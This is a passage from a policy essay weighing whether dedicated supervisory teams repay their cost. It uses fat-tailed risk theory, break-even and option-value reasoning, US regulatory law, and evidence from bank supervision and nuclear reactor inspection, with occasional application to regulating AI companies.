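If the tail is thin, an analyst can ignore everything beyond $10 billion and still be almost exactly right. In the fat-tailed case, each row adds twice as much as the one before, so the $10 trillion loss contributes more than all the smaller losses together, although it is the least likely and the one we know least about. If the table continued forever, the total would grow without limit.

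In Weitzman's model, a dollar also matters more to a poor society than to a rich one, so a loss that leaves people destitute counts for more than its value in money. He finds that expected harm then becomes infinite unless the analyst limits how bad the worst case can be. He sets this limit with something like the value of a statistical life, applied to civilisation as a whole.

The answer then depends heavily on the choice of limit. Expected harm is $630 million a year if the fat-tailed losses in the table stop at $100 trillion, and about $2.6 billion a year if they continue to $10 quadrillion. The higher limit isn't absurd, since 8 billion deaths at $10 million each would come to $80 quadrillion, but we can't determine which limit to use from any accident record.

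The economist William Nordhaus agrees in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the choice of probability distribution is important, but he finds that the infinite result needs special conditions, which many uncertain situations don't meet. These conditions concern the form of the uncertainty and society's aversion to risk (Nordhaus, 2010).

The table's total is sensitive to how fast the probability falls as losses grow. If the probability fell a hundredfold with each tenfold increase in loss, the tail would still be fat by Weitzman's definition, but the rows would add $10 million, $1 million, $0.1 million and so on, never totalling more than about $11 million. Everyday behaviour is also evidence against infinite values. People drive to a restaurant despite a tiny chance of dying on the way, which they would never do if they thought any chance of death outweighed every finite benefit.

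Evidence can also lower the estimated probability of extreme outcomes. Weitzman used 22 studies and a rough allowance for greenhouse gases escaping from thawing soil to estimate a 5 per cent chance of more than 10°C of eventual warming and a 1 per cent chance of more than 20°C. He called these estimates "unbelievably crude". The studies' upper estimates of warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, each with a 5 per cent chance of being exceeded, averaged about 7°C. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change judged that a doubling would very likely cause between 2°C and 5°C of warming.

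Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was much more committed to the basic ideas than to the particular mathematics, and those ideas survive Nordhaus's objections fairly well. Expected harm can be finite and still come mostly from cases nobody has seen, and an analysis based on ordinary accidents would then miss most of it.

But this doesn't settle whether to have a supervisory team. If H were infinite, any measure that reduced it by any fraction would pass the test, including a yearly audit or a second team to watch the first. A government with limited money would still have to compare how much each measure reduced the chance of disaster. Supervision might also have a fat tail, for example if thieves could steal dangerous secrets from the supervisors. Then both sides of the inequality would be infinite, and comparing them would be meaningless.

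### Working backwards from the cost

Break-even analysis, a way of working out how much good a measure would have to do to cover its cost, is a practical response to these problems. Cass Sunstein, who from 2009 to 2012 ran the White House office that reviews regulations, defends the method in *The Limits of Quantification* (2014).

Circular A-4, the White House's manual for agencies' cost-benefit analysis, also recommends it. Under the 2003 version, an agency that can't put a value on an important benefit should work out how small the benefit could be before the rule stopped being worthwhile. The Biden administration replaced that version in 2023, but in January 2025 President Trump ordered the White House budget office to withdraw the replacement and bring back the 2003 text.

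The Justice Department used the method in 2012 for standards to prevent sexual abuse in prisons, which it expected to cost about $470 million a year. It couldn't predict how many assaults the standards would prevent, but it calculated that preventing roughly 1 per cent of assaults would justify the cost. It's easy to believe that serious standards would do at least that.

The method can be used even with ranges as wide as Coates's. Across the studies the Basel committee reviewed, lowering the yearly chance of a crisis by one percentage point was worth 0.2 per cent of output a year if economies recover and 0.6 per cent if they don't. In an economy of $30 trillion, about the size of America's, that is $60 billion or $180 billion a year. A supervision programme costing $3 billion a year would therefore break even if it lowered the yearly chance of a crisis by 0.05 percentage points in the first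 case or 0.017 in the second. Even the larger reduction, from 4.5 per cent to 4.45 per cent, would mean preventing only about one crisis in ninety.

So the threefold disagreement about the cost of a crisis probably wouldn't change the decision. The decision depends on whether the programme would prevent at least one crisis in ninety. No country has had enough crises to check this, although the requirement seems modest. The programme could prevent none if the supervisors were captured by the firms they oversee, or if they all missed the same danger.

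Break-even analysis also lets an analyst combine two guesses into one. If an accident has annual probability p and supervision prevents a fraction r of accidents, then r × p is the average number of accidents prevented each year. Supervision is worth its cost if that number is at least its annual cost divided by the cost of an accident. A team that costs $30 million a year and guards against a $100 billion accident breaks even if it prevents one every 3,333 years on average. Someone who thinks the accident likely and the team weak can therefore agree with someone who thinks the reverse on whether the team is worth its cost.

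The method is most useful when the break-even reduction is either tiny or impossible across the whole range of believable figures. It is much less useful when the reduction is tiny at one end of the range and impossible at the other. The imaginary firm's team costs $3 million a year. If H could be anything from $2 million to $200 million, the break-even reduction is anywhere from 150 per cent to 1.5 per cent, so the analyst has only replaced a guess about the team's benefit with a guess about H.

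Officials can also accept small percentages too easily. Suppose they consider thirty safety measures for one firm, and each must remove 5 per cent of the firm's expected harm to justify its cost. Each figure sounds plausible, but together the measures would have to remove 150 per cent of the harm. Analysts can avoid this mistake by adding the measures one at a time and counting the earlier ones as part of the next-best regime.

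### Paying for information

Wills expects a government to learn from having a team, which might make the team worthwhile even if it prevents no accidents at first. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value."

The value of the information supervisors gather depends on how it would change a decision. Imagine a new industry with a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous, in which case it would cause $100 billion of expected harm a year. A strict rule would prevent all of this harm but would cost $20 billion a year in lost products. A government that had to decide now would leave the industry alone, because the overall expected harm of $10 billion a year is less than the cost of the rule. If supervisors could find out in time whether the industry was dangerous, the government could impose the rule only if it was, at an average cost of $2 billion a year. The supervisors'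 information would therefore be worth up to $8 billion a year.

The information is worth most when the decision is close. If the chance of danger were 20 per cent, the government would have no reason to prefer either choice, and the information would be worth $16 billion. At 1 per cent it would be worth $0.8 billion, and at 90 per cent $2 billion, because the government would probably make the right choice anyway. The information would be worth nothing if a newspaper would have revealed the danger just as early, or if politicians would have ignored the supervisors' warning.

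In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) base a strategy for AI on this idea. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now while they gather information, protect whistleblowers, test models and hire experts. They think this capacity would take years to build, so a government that waited until the danger was obvious would be too late.

Their proposals are mostly lighter than dedicated continuous supervision. One example is a reporting rule the Biden administration proposed, under which about five companies would each have emailed the government every few months. They propose adding audits once reporting works well. The case for a permanent team therefore depends on what the team would learn beyond those reports and audits, for example by talking to a company's staff. Option value alone doesn't support the claim that the team would get better information.

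Another difficulty is that a supervisory agency would probably be hard to change once it exists, as Winter and Bullock observe of regulatory systems. If the agency kept growing after the evidence showed little danger, the government would have lost some of the flexibility it created the agency to gain.

They go further and argue that governments should spend almost without limit on keeping their options open. If AI might change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, "virtually anything" that improves the odds even marginally is worth the money. In their view, a policy with a 95 per cent chance of being wasted would still be justified a thousand times over. They make an exception for harm to innovation.

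To test this with a deliberately enormous stake, suppose the difference between a good and a bad outcome is worth $1 quadrillion, and a measure costs $1 billion and has a 5 per cent chance of working. The measure breaks even if, when it works, it raises the chance of a good outcome by 1 in 50,000. For the benefit to be a thousand times the cost, it would have to raise that chance by two percentage points, which is a lot for one policy. If it raised that chance by one in a million, it would be worth only $50 million, a twentieth of its cost.

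The claim therefore holds for many cheap measures, but not for "virtually anything". It also comes with an important qualification, that governments should be wary of interventions that backfire. If the $1 billion measure had a 4 per cent chance of doing equal harm as well as its 5 per cent chance of doing good, the improvement it needed would be five times as large.

Winter and Bullock raise another objection elsewhere in their own essay, where they doubt arguments that treat the harm from AI as infinite, because AI might also prevent a catastrophe such as a nuclear war or a pandemic. A government that took this seriously would have to weigh delay on the same enormous scale as safety. Their exception for innovation would then matter a great deal for a permanent team, since much of the burden it could place on society is delayed products and engineers' time.

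### What American law requires

Since 1981, American presidents have required most federal agencies to weigh the costs and benefits of major rules. The current main order, issued in 1993, requires a full analysis of any rule likely to affect the economy by $100 million or more a year, and of some others that would seriously harm an industry or competition. The White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) reviews the analysis and can send a rule back.

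Independent agencies, including the Federal Reserve and the NRC, were long outside this system. In February 2025 President Trump ordered them to submit their significant rules to OIRA. The order covers the Federal Reserve's regulation and supervision of banks but not its decisions on interest rates. Posner and Weyl had called for such an order ten years earlier.

Courts have taken different positions on how much an agency must quantify. In 2011 a federal appeals court struck down a Securities and Exchange Commission rule because the agency had not properly assessed the rule's economic effects. Two years later a federal judge accepted a rule that Congress had required for a humanitarian purpose, even though its benefits had not been quantified. Coates thinks judges are bad at reviewing cost-benefit analysis, and he, Posner and Weyl all think it is too early for courts to enforce it. Revesz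 (2016), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Structure of the Administrative State*, argues that White House review can't replace court review but may make judges more willing to accept an agency's analysis.

The costs of an AI rule could be easier to estimate than its benefits. Companies can estimate the sales they would lose if a rule delayed a product, but there is no record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate the benefit of preventing one. Break-even analysis would help. A rule that cost $500 million a year to guard against a $1 trillion disaster would have to lower the yearly chance of that disaster by 1 in 2,000 to break even. Courts generally ask whether an agency has reasonably explained its choices, so an honest break-even calculation might well survive a lawsuit, but the agency would still have to explain why it thought the rule could reduce the risk by that much.

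Another order from January 2025 could be a bigger obstacle. It requires agencies to identify ten existing rules to repeal for each new one and limits the total cost of new rules, whatever their benefits. An agency under such a limit might have to drop an AI rule that clearly passed a cost-benefit test. Congress could avoid this by writing the rule's requirements into a statute, because these orders bind only agencies.

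These requirements mostly don't apply to supervision. An agency would need a rule defining which companies it covered and what they had to report, but if it covered only a handful, the rule might cost less than $100 million a year. A supervisor who then asked one company to delay a product would not be making a rule, so she would not have to estimate the cost first, even if the delay cost more than $100 million.

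## Whether supervision repays its cost in banking

Economists have more evidence about supervision in banking than in most industries, because there are thousands of banks and hundreds have failed. The natural baseline for testing whether r × H > C + B for the eight largest American banks is a yearly examination. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2016) reports that American supervisors mostly worked that way until the early 1990s. An examiner judged the quality of a bank's loans as they stood on one date. Supervisors of large banks now spend much of their time on how the bank manages its risks, which is harder to judge in a single visit.

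### The harm banks can do

When an American bank fails, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) protects insured depositors, usually by selling the bank to another bank, and bears any loss. Correia, Luck and Verner found in *Supervising Failing Banks* (2025) that this loss averages 23 cents per dollar of the failed bank's assets. The nearly 500 bank failures between 2008 and 2013 cost the FDIC roughly $70 billion.

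The financial crisis around those failures cost far more, because people who had never dealt with a failed bank lost jobs and sales when credit became scarce. *Systemic Banking Crises Revisited* (Laeven and Valencia, 2018) puts the American loss at about 30 per cent of a year's output, which was more than $4 trillion at the time, or about 60 times what the FDIC lost. This may be too low, since it covers only the first few years and Tarullo cites considerable evidence that an economy never fully returns to its old path after a financial crisis.

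Laeven and Valencia list two American banking crises between 1970 and 2017. That implies about a 4 per cent chance of a crisis each year, close to the Basel committee's figure of 4.5 per cent. A crisis like the last one would cost $9 trillion in a $30 trillion economy, so expected harm would be about $360 billion a year.

We can't simply use that figure as H. Both crises happened under supervision, which may have prevented others. But firms other than the eight banks contributed to the last crisis, and banks now have to fund more of their lending with their owners' money, which should make crises rarer. The table gives three rough estimates for the eight banks together, based on assumed probabilities and shares.

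| Estimate | Yearly chance of a crisis | Cost of a crisis | Share due to the eight banks | H per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1% | $6 trillion | 25% | $15 billion |
| Middle | 2% | $6 trillion | 50% | $60 billion |
| High | 4% | $9 trillion | 50% | $180 billion |

### What the supervisors cost

Correia and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Greg Baer, who heads the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group for large banks. He estimated that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency had over 3,000 full-time examiners and the Federal Reserve had more than 2,300. If each costs $300,000 a year in pay and overheads, the total is about $1.6 billion a year. The Office's whole budget is roughly $1.2 billion a year, most of it from fees on banks.

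Most of these examiners work on banks too small to have a dedicated team. In 2012 the Comptroller told the Senate that his agency had about 65 examiners on site at JPMorgan Chase. Adding the Federal Reserve's team and a share of its specialists gives perhaps 100 officials for a bank of that size. If all eight banks had 100 each, the bill would be about $240 million a year. This overstates the extra staff cost, because yearly examinations would need some of these people anyway.

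Costs appear to be of a similar scale in Europe. The European Central Bank directly supervises about 110 large banks through standing teams, and it charged banks about €650 million for supervision in 2023. That is around €6 million per bank, not counting the pay of the many team members supplied by national authorities.

Compliance cost is much harder to estimate and is probably larger. In a 2024 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, large banks reported that employee hours spent on compliance had risen by about 60 per cent since 2016, roughly three times as fast as total hours. The banks have an interest in reporting a high figure, and they included the work of obeying rules, most of which they would have to do even without a dedicated supervisory team.

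If each of the eight banks employed 1,000 people just to meet its dedicated supervisors' demands, at the same $300,000 per person, compliance would cost $2.4 billion a year. That would be ten bank employees for every official. The ratio is only a guess, but not an absurd one, because one request for data can occupy many people.

### What more supervision does to a bank

The best way to measure r would be to compare a bank that has a dedicated team with a similar bank that has only yearly examinations. None of the main studies does this. Hirtle and colleagues came closest, but they measured supervisors' attention in general, including examinations, meetings and the analysis of internal reports.

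The researchers used the fact that the Federal Reserve divides the country into twelve districts. A bank with $50 billion of assets might be among the five largest in the Kansas City district but would be far from the top in New York. Examiners spend more time on a district's largest banks, even after allowing for size, complexity and supervisory rating. The researchers therefore matched each district's five largest banks with similar banks in other districts that were not among the five largest there.

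The banks that got more attention from supervisors had 15 to 25 per cent fewer bad loans as a share of lending, and their earnings were steadier. The gap was widest in downturns, when a bank failure does the most damage. A 20 per cent increase in supervisors' hours was associated with a 9 to 10 per cent fall in the volatility of earnings, which the researchers considered comparable to the effect of raising a bank's capital by 1.5 to 2 percentage points. The more closely supervised banks were no less profitable and did not grow significantly more slowly.

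These results make supervision look very cheap. For a $50 billion bank, 1.5 percentage points of capital is $750 million, while 20 per cent more time from a team of ten would cost about $600,000 a year. But the results may overstate the benefit of supervision. The largest bank in a region may have loyal customers and therefore more to lose, so it might be cautious whoever supervised it. The researchers tried to allow for this but could not rule it out. We also cannot learn much about JPMorgan Chase from their method, because no similar bank ranks outside the top five in its own district.

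John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche studied a sudden loss of supervision in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (2021). In 1983, a regional supervisor of thrifts (lenders that took deposits and mostly made home loans) moved its office from Little Rock to Dallas. Most of its supervisory staff quit instead of moving, so the region's thrifts faced fewer examinations for reasons unrelated to their own condition. The thrifts took more risks, and more of them failed. The region included Texas, where oil and property prices later collapsed, so the change in what thrifts invested in is better evidence of supervision's effect than the failures are.

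This study of ordinary examination shows that removing most of a supervisor's staff can be dangerous, but it doesn't measure how much a permanent team adds to a yearly visit. More frequent visits may provide some of that benefit. Hirtle and colleagues cite a study in which banks required by law to be examined more often had lower loan losses and higher profits, and others in which banks took more risk after a nearby supervisory office closed.

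Examiners who work close to a bank may learn things that its accounts don't show. *Supervision Matters* (2026), a set of conference slides from Columbia SIPA, summarises research in which supervisors' ratings mostly reflected public data but also contained some private insight. Ratings were more informative when examiners worked on site or nearby. That supports the argument for dedicated staff, though an examiner can be nearby without working on only one bank.

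In *Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision* (2022), Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend used supervisors' timesheets to model how the Federal Reserve divides its supervisory hours between banks and to estimate how much those hours reduce risk. They found that the hours reduce risk significantly and that large banks need fewer of them per dollar of assets. After 2008 the Federal Reserve moved hours toward the largest banks. In the model, this raised the average risk across all banks because the smaller ones got less attention.

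Their model covers all of a supervisor's hours, whether or not she belongs to a dedicated team. It suggests that when good examiners are scarce, the harm one would have prevented at smaller banks counts against assigning her to a large one. The move may still have been right, since one giant bank can do more damage than many small ones.

### Stricter examiners and cheaper failures

Correia and colleagues used confidential records from 2000 to 2023 to compare strict with lenient examination. Many smaller American banks alternate between examinations led by federal officials and those led by state officials, who tend to be more lenient. When Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, a bank whose last examination had been state-led was due for a federal one. A bank's place in the rotation had nothing to do with its health, so the researchers could treat that place as nearly random.

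The main sample was about 3,600 banks, all with less than $10 billion of assets and good ratings before the crisis. Strict examiners made banks admit losses earlier, and those banks paid out less to shareholders. The table compares banks that had a strict examiner early in the crisis with those that did not.

| Outcome | Effect of stricter supervision | Average in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of public enforcement action | 5.7 percentage points higher | 18% |
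| Chance of failure by the end of 2013 | 3.2 percentage points higher | 3.4% |
| Time until closure, if the bank failed | about 430 days shorter | about 960 days |
| FDIC's loss, if the bank failed | 9 percentage points of assets lower | 22% of assets |
| Growth in lending to the end of 2013 | 5.8 percentage points lower | 14% |

Strict supervision caused more failures because supervisors usually decide when an insolvent bank closes, and strict ones were quicker to close banks that lenient ones left open. Of 557 commercial banks that failed after 2000, all but 28 failed on a Friday, the day the FDIC prefers. The researchers compare supervisors to restaurant inspectors, who can shut an unsafe kitchen but can't rescue a failing restaurant.

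Strict supervision can reduce the FDIC's loss on each bank failure and still increase its total losses. Suppose half the banks were assigned strict examiners and all banks were the same size. The estimates then imply that about 5 per cent of the strictly examined banks failed, costing the FDIC about 20 per cent of the failed banks' assets. About 1.8 per cent of the other banks failed, costing it about 29 per cent. That amounts to a loss of about $1 billion for every $100 billion of bank assets under strict supervision and about $0.5 billion under lenient supervision, because strictly examined banks failed nearly three times as often.

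This sum leaves out the harm an insolvent bank does by staying open, such as gambling with insured deposits or lending more to borrowers who will never repay. The estimate of the FDIC's loss is uncertain because it rests on only 116 failures and is significant only at the 10 per cent level. The study is good evidence that examiners change what banks do, but it doesn't show that stricter examination reduced the total harm. The researchers decline to judge whether supervisors closed too many banks or too few.

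The loss of credit probably faded, since by 2018 the researchers could no longer detect a difference in lending between the two groups. Some of the missing loans may also have been ones a healthy bank would have refused. Correia and colleagues have since revised the paper and still find that strict supervision makes bank failures cheaper but can reduce credit. In Liberty Street Economics (2026), they put more weight on how supervisors make troubled banks recognise losses, which produces the accounts that supervisors later act on.

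All of this concerns ordinary examination of small banks, mostly ones that failed because borrowers didn't repay. A large bank can fail for other reasons.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank served technology start-ups in California. It quadrupled in size within a few years and was the country's sixteenth-largest bank at the end of 2022. The Federal Reserve assigned it a dedicated team in 2021, although the bank was never in the programme for the eight largest banks.

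The bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term government and mortgage bonds. Each one-point rise in interest rates lowered the value of its bonds by about 6 per cent, and rates rose by more than four points in a year. Accounting rules let the bank ignore most of these losses unless it sold the bonds. It reported $15 billion in equity at the end of 2022, but at market prices its equity was about minus $3 billion. About 94 per cent of its deposits were uninsured, compared with about 45 per cent across the industry, so its customers had a strong reason to withdraw their money.

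Supervisors criticised how the bank managed its liquidity in late 2021, and rated its governance and controls deficient in August 2022. According to the Federal Reserve's own review, the bank had 31 open criticisms when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. But Tarullo concludes from the published records that supervisors looked mainly at the bank's liquidity procedures, and much less at how weak its position had become. Its government bonds seem to have reassured them, because the government was certain to repay.

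Supervisors were also slow to act. The bank fell short of a liquidity requirement in July 2022, and they took no action, apparently because they accepted its argument that the problem was merely operational. When the bank's own models showed too much risk, it changed the models' assumptions instead of reducing the risk. Supervisors were still preparing a formal agreement to make the bank fix its problems when it failed.

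On 8 March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank announced that it had lost $1.8 billion by selling bonds and needed new capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day and were expected to withdraw $100 billion the day after, so regulators closed the bank. The FDIC first estimated its loss from the failure at about $20 billion. Signature Bank and First Republic Bank failed within two months, and the FDIC's first estimates for all three banks totaled about $35 billion. First Republic might have survived if the other two failures had not frightened its depositors.

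The supervisors had access to the bank, and professional investors already knew about the bond losses from its public accounts. A rule requiring the bank to subtract those losses from its capital would have exposed the problem without a dedicated supervisory team, and regulators proposed such a rule again in March 2026. The failure is therefore partly an argument for improving the next-best regime.

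It also shows why r can be small even when supervisors notice many problems. If a team notices 60 per cent of dangerous problems and acts in time on half of those, it can prevent at most 30 per cent of the harm.

A dedicated team doesn't obviously pay for itself at a bank of this size. Suppose a team of 20 costs $6 million a year and causes ten times that in compliance costs, for a total of $66 million. If the bank has a 1 in 200 chance each year of a failure that costs $20 billion, H is $100 million, and the team has to prevent two-thirds of it to break even. But if such a failure also has a 1 in 100 chance of setting off a $9 trillion crisis, H rises to $550 million and the team has to prevent only 12 per cent of it. Most of the case for the team then depends on the danger to other banks.

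### Why supervision may keep failing

Tarullo argues that bank supervision is likely to fail from time to time even when the people in charge want it to be rigorous. He thinks the problems at Silicon Valley Bank can't be blamed only on the officials who supervised it or the leaders who appointed them, because the shortcomings at the three banks lasted for several years, under leaders appointed by presidents of both parties.

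Few people want strict supervision while the economy is doing well, because households and businesses want loans and a banking crisis seems remote. In January 2006 regulators proposed guidance to restrain risky lending on commercial property, and members of Congress from both parties complained that it would harm growth. More than 500 banks failed over the next several years, many after heavy losses on such loans.

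Large banks have also grown faster than the staff who supervise them. The five largest American bank holding companies had $2.3 trillion of assets in 1999 and $13.2 trillion in 2024, more than tripling after inflation, while the number of examiners at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency grew by only about 27 per cent. The banks' business also became more complicated, and Tarullo doubts that the average supervisor of a large bank has the expertise to find hidden risks that the rules don't already address.

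Outsiders can't easily correct these weaknesses. A bank that thinks its supervisors are too strict can complain to their superiors or to a friendly member of Congress. If the supervisors are too lenient, the problem may stay hidden until a recession exposes the bad loans years later. Even senior officials at the agency depend on what the team tells them.

Those senior officials respond by giving their staff procedures to follow, which Tarullo considers the least appreciated part of the problem. A manager can easily check whether an examiner completed a procedure, but not whether she used good judgement. This gives examiners a reason to concentrate on paperwork, which burdens the bank and can distract them from an unusual danger. In the formula, C rises and r falls. Tarullo finds this account of examiners' incentives more convincing than the usual explanations based on capture, partly because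 banks have reason to hire rigorous examiners.

Tarullo reads the research as a whole as showing that supervision has made banks safer, and he points out that we seldom hear about the failures it prevented. But his argument limits what we can infer from studies of ordinary times. He cites a recent study of confidential ratings, in which Mehdi Beyhaghi and colleagues found that examiners become more permissive during booms and stricter after trouble. If dangers build up mainly during booms, supervisors may prevent a smaller share of the harm from crises than of the harm from ordinary failures, and nearly all of H comes from crises.

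Fixed rules face some of the same political pressure. Congress and the agencies can weaken them in good times, but they usually have to do so in public. An agency's leaders can relax supervision with an internal instruction, and outsiders may not be able to tell how much has changed.

### The cuts since 2025

In October 2025 Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told staff that she planned to cut the supervision and regulation division by about 30 per cent. The division would shrink from about 500 people to about 350 by the end of 2026, mostly through retirements, voluntary departures and unfilled vacancies, according to Banking Dive.

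Free Malaysia Today's *US Fed official defends easing of bank oversight as concerns mount* (2025) reports that the cut of 150 posts applies to the Federal Reserve's division in Washington. Most of the Fed's examiners work for the regional Reserve Banks. The whole system had about 3,700 supervisory staff in 2022, so the cut is about 4 per cent of the total. But the Washington staff set policy and review important decisions, so the effect on supervision could be proportionally greater.

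Bowman gave her reasons in a speech on the day of the announcement. She said that bank regulation had become overly complicated and had imposed "unnecessary and significant costs" on banks and their customers, according to PYMNTS's *Federal Reserve to Cut Staff and Management Layers at Supervision Division*. She also wants supervisors to concentrate on serious financial risks and spend less time on processes and documentation. The case of Silicon Valley Bank partly supports her view, since its supervisors paid too much attention to process.

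Michael Barr, her predecessor as vice chair, warned that the cuts would make supervisors slower and weaker in responding to risks. He said the Federal Reserve had taken nearly a decade to build up its staff. If he is right, a future leader who wanted stricter supervision might have to spend years rebuilding it.

The Federal Reserve also now lets a large bank count as "well managed" with a slightly deficient rating in one of three categories, according to American Banker's *Large bank ratings improve under revised Fed review system*. More banks then counted as well managed, but this is weak evidence that they became safer. Silicon Valley Bank's only deficient rating in August 2022 was for governance and controls, so it would have counted as well managed under the new policy.

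In April 2026 the Federal Reserve began requiring specific approval before supervisors examine several banks on the same question. Tarullo accepts that some limits on these examinations are justified but thinks this one may go too far. The latest change is the October 2026 plan for five regional leaders. The law firm Orrick (2026) reports that most large institutions were rated satisfactory in all three categories at the end of 2025. Those ratings came too early to show the effect of the cuts, and any harm might not appear until the next downturn.

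Removing 150 posts at $300,000 each would save $45 million a year. Assuming a crisis would cost $9 trillion, the staff cut would lose money if it raised the yearly chance of a crisis by more than 1 in 200,000, a change too small for anyone to detect. Bowman could reply that the larger saving is in what banks spend to satisfy supervisors. If the whole programme of changes saved banks $2 billion a year, it would be worthwhile unless it raised the yearly chance of a crisis by more than about 1 in 4,500.

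### A sum for the eight largest banks

The last cost is the benefit society forgoes when banks lend less. The eight banks have roughly $4.5 trillion of loans. If dedicated supervision reduces their lending by 1 per cent, or $45 billion, and society loses 2 cents a year for each dollar not lent, the loss is $0.9 billion a year. Adding $0.24 billion for officials and $2.4 billion for compliance gives a total cost of about $3.5 billion a year.

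A critic could reasonably choose higher figures. If compliance cost $1 billion a year at each bank, and lending fell by the 5.8 per cent that Correia and colleagues found at small banks in the crisis, the total would be about $13.5 billion. The next table shows, for each case, how much of the expected harm the teams would have to prevent beyond what yearly examinations already prevent.

| Expected harm from the eight banks | Break-even reduction if costs are $3.5 billion | Break-even reduction if costs are $13.5 billion |
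|---|---|---|
| $15 billion a year | 23% | 90% |
| $60 billion a year | 6% | 22% |
| $180 billion a year | 2% | 7% |

A reduction of 2 to 7 per cent seems plausible, given how much banks' behaviour in the studies changed with the amount and strictness of supervision. A reduction of 90 per cent is unrealistic. The cases that need 22 or 23 per cent are hard to judge, because a team would have to spot a large share of the dangers that lead to crises and act on them during a boom, when Tarullo expects supervision to be weakest.

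If the lower cost figure is right, dedicated teams at these eight banks probably repay their cost unless crises have become much rarer than they were before 2008, but they might not if the higher figure is right. The biggest difference between the two figures is compliance cost, which the Federal Reserve could estimate much better by asking each bank to record the time its staff spend on supervisors' requests.

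## Whether supervision repays its cost in nuclear power

The costs of supervision are easier to find in nuclear power than in banking, because the NRC publishes its budget, bills plants by the hour and counts inspection hours. The harm is harder to estimate because a large American power reactor has melted down only once, at Three Mile Island, and almost no radiation escaped. H therefore has to come largely from engineers' calculations.

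### How often a core melts

Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a reactor shuts down, and it melts if cooling fails for long enough. A reactor's core damage frequency is the yearly chance of serious damage to its fuel. Engineers estimate it by listing the events that could start an accident, then working out the chance that each safety system fails when needed.

Suppose a plant loses its outside power once every 30 years, with a 1 in 1,000 chance that its backup generators all fail too and then a 1 in 5 chance that nobody restores power in time. Multiplying these gives a 1 in 150,000 chance each year that this sequence damages the core. Engineers add up thousands of sequences, including fires, which the NRC's staff consider a significant part of the total. Estimates for American reactors mostly fall between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 a year, and the NRC's goal is no more than 1 in 10,000.

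The method can go badly wrong if one cause disables several systems at once. At Fukushima the tsunami flooded nearly all the backup generators within minutes. The Center for Public Integrity's *Nuclear miscalculation* criticises American regulation for relying on such calculations, because they assume floods and earthquakes will stay within the limits experts predict.

A government study in 1975 put the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. The meltdown at Three Mile Island came four years later, when American power reactors had run for a combined total of only about 500 years. If the estimate was right, the chance of a meltdown that early was about 2.5 per cent, so either the country was unlucky or the risk was higher than the study estimated.

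American reactors have since run for roughly 4,400 reactor-years without another meltdown. The chance of this is about 80 per cent if the core damage frequency is 1 in 20,000 reactor-years, and about 41 per cent if it is 1 in 5,000, so the record doesn't rule out either. Worldwide, five large power reactors have melted down in about 20,000 reactor-years, or one per 4,000 reactor-years. But Chernobyl's design was never used for American power plants, and three of the five melted down because of the same tsunami.

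Near misses are more common than meltdowns, so they are better evidence of recent trends. The NRC counts "precursors", faults or events that raised the chance of core damage by at least 1 in a million. According to the NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), the yearly number of precursors has fallen by about 60 per cent since 2000. Sudden shutdowns are about half as common as they were in the early 2000s, despite a slight recent rise. American reactors have probably become safer, and a frequency of 1 in 5,000 now looks pessimistic.

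### What a meltdown costs

If the containment holds, the main losses are the plant and the clean-up. Removing the damaged fuel at Three Mile Island cost about $1 billion at the time. Today, a reasonable estimate for losing a reactor and cleaning it up is $10 billion.

A large release of radioactive material costs far more. In December 2023 the Japanese government put the cost of the Fukushima disaster at 23.4 trillion yen, or about $160 billion at 150 yen to the dollar. This includes 9.2 trillion yen for compensation, 8 trillion for decommissioning the plant, and 6.2 trillion for decontaminating land and storing the soil. It excludes the cost of replacing electricity from Japan's other reactors, which all shut down for a time. In 2019 the Japan Center for Economic Research, a private institute, estimated the cost of clean-up and compensation at between 35 trillion and 81 trillion yen (about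 $540 billion at the higher figure).

The chance that a core melt leads to a large release depends on the containment. The NRC's safety goals imply a chance of about 10 per cent. The agency's study of one plant with a Fukushima-type containment found a 75 per cent chance of containment failure, though such plants have since installed stronger vents. The average chance of a large release across American reactors may be between 10 and 30 per cent.

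The table multiplies these figures out for the country's 95 reactors. The middle row is a compromise between the other two.

| Estimate | Yearly chance of core damage per reactor | Chance of a large release | Cost of a release | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 in 50,000 | 10% | $160 billion | $50 million |
| Middle | 1 in 20,000 | 20% | $250 billion | $285 million |
| High | 1 in 5,000 | 30% | $500 billion | $3 billion |

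The high figure is sixty times the low one, and the largest part of the gap comes from the core damage frequency. All three figures are for plants that already have inspectors, so they are estimates of h, the harm that remains under supervision, not H.

### What inspection costs

A reactor's yearly fee is a poor measure of the cost of inspecting the reactor. The NRC's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) sets the fee at $5.55 million, or $5.88 million with a charge for spent fuel. According to the NRC's budget request for 2027, this fee generally pays for research, rulemaking and other work outside licensing and oversight. Plants pay for inspections mostly through hourly bills.

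The same budget lists oversight separately from other work on operating reactors. In 2026 the agency had $138 million for oversight, $80 million for licensing, $43 million for research and $7 million for writing rules. Oversight includes more than inspection. For 2027 the agency asked for $65 million and the equivalent of 280 full-time staff to inspect power reactors and assess their performance.

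That $65 million excludes much of the agency's overheads. The agency's hourly rate of $337 includes them, and an employee spends about 1,481 hours a year on direct work, so the full cost of one employee is about $500,000 a year. The 280 staff therefore cost $140 million, or $2.6 million for each of the 54 plants. This is about a fifth of the $682 million that the agency budgeted for power reactors in 2026, so cutting inspection could remove only a small part of the cost of nuclear regulation.

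Each plant has at least two resident inspectors, or at least 108 in total. They cost about $54 million a year, or $1 million per plant. This is the best figure for the staff cost of dedicated continuous supervision, because the NRC could instead inspect every plant from its regional offices, as it did before 1978.

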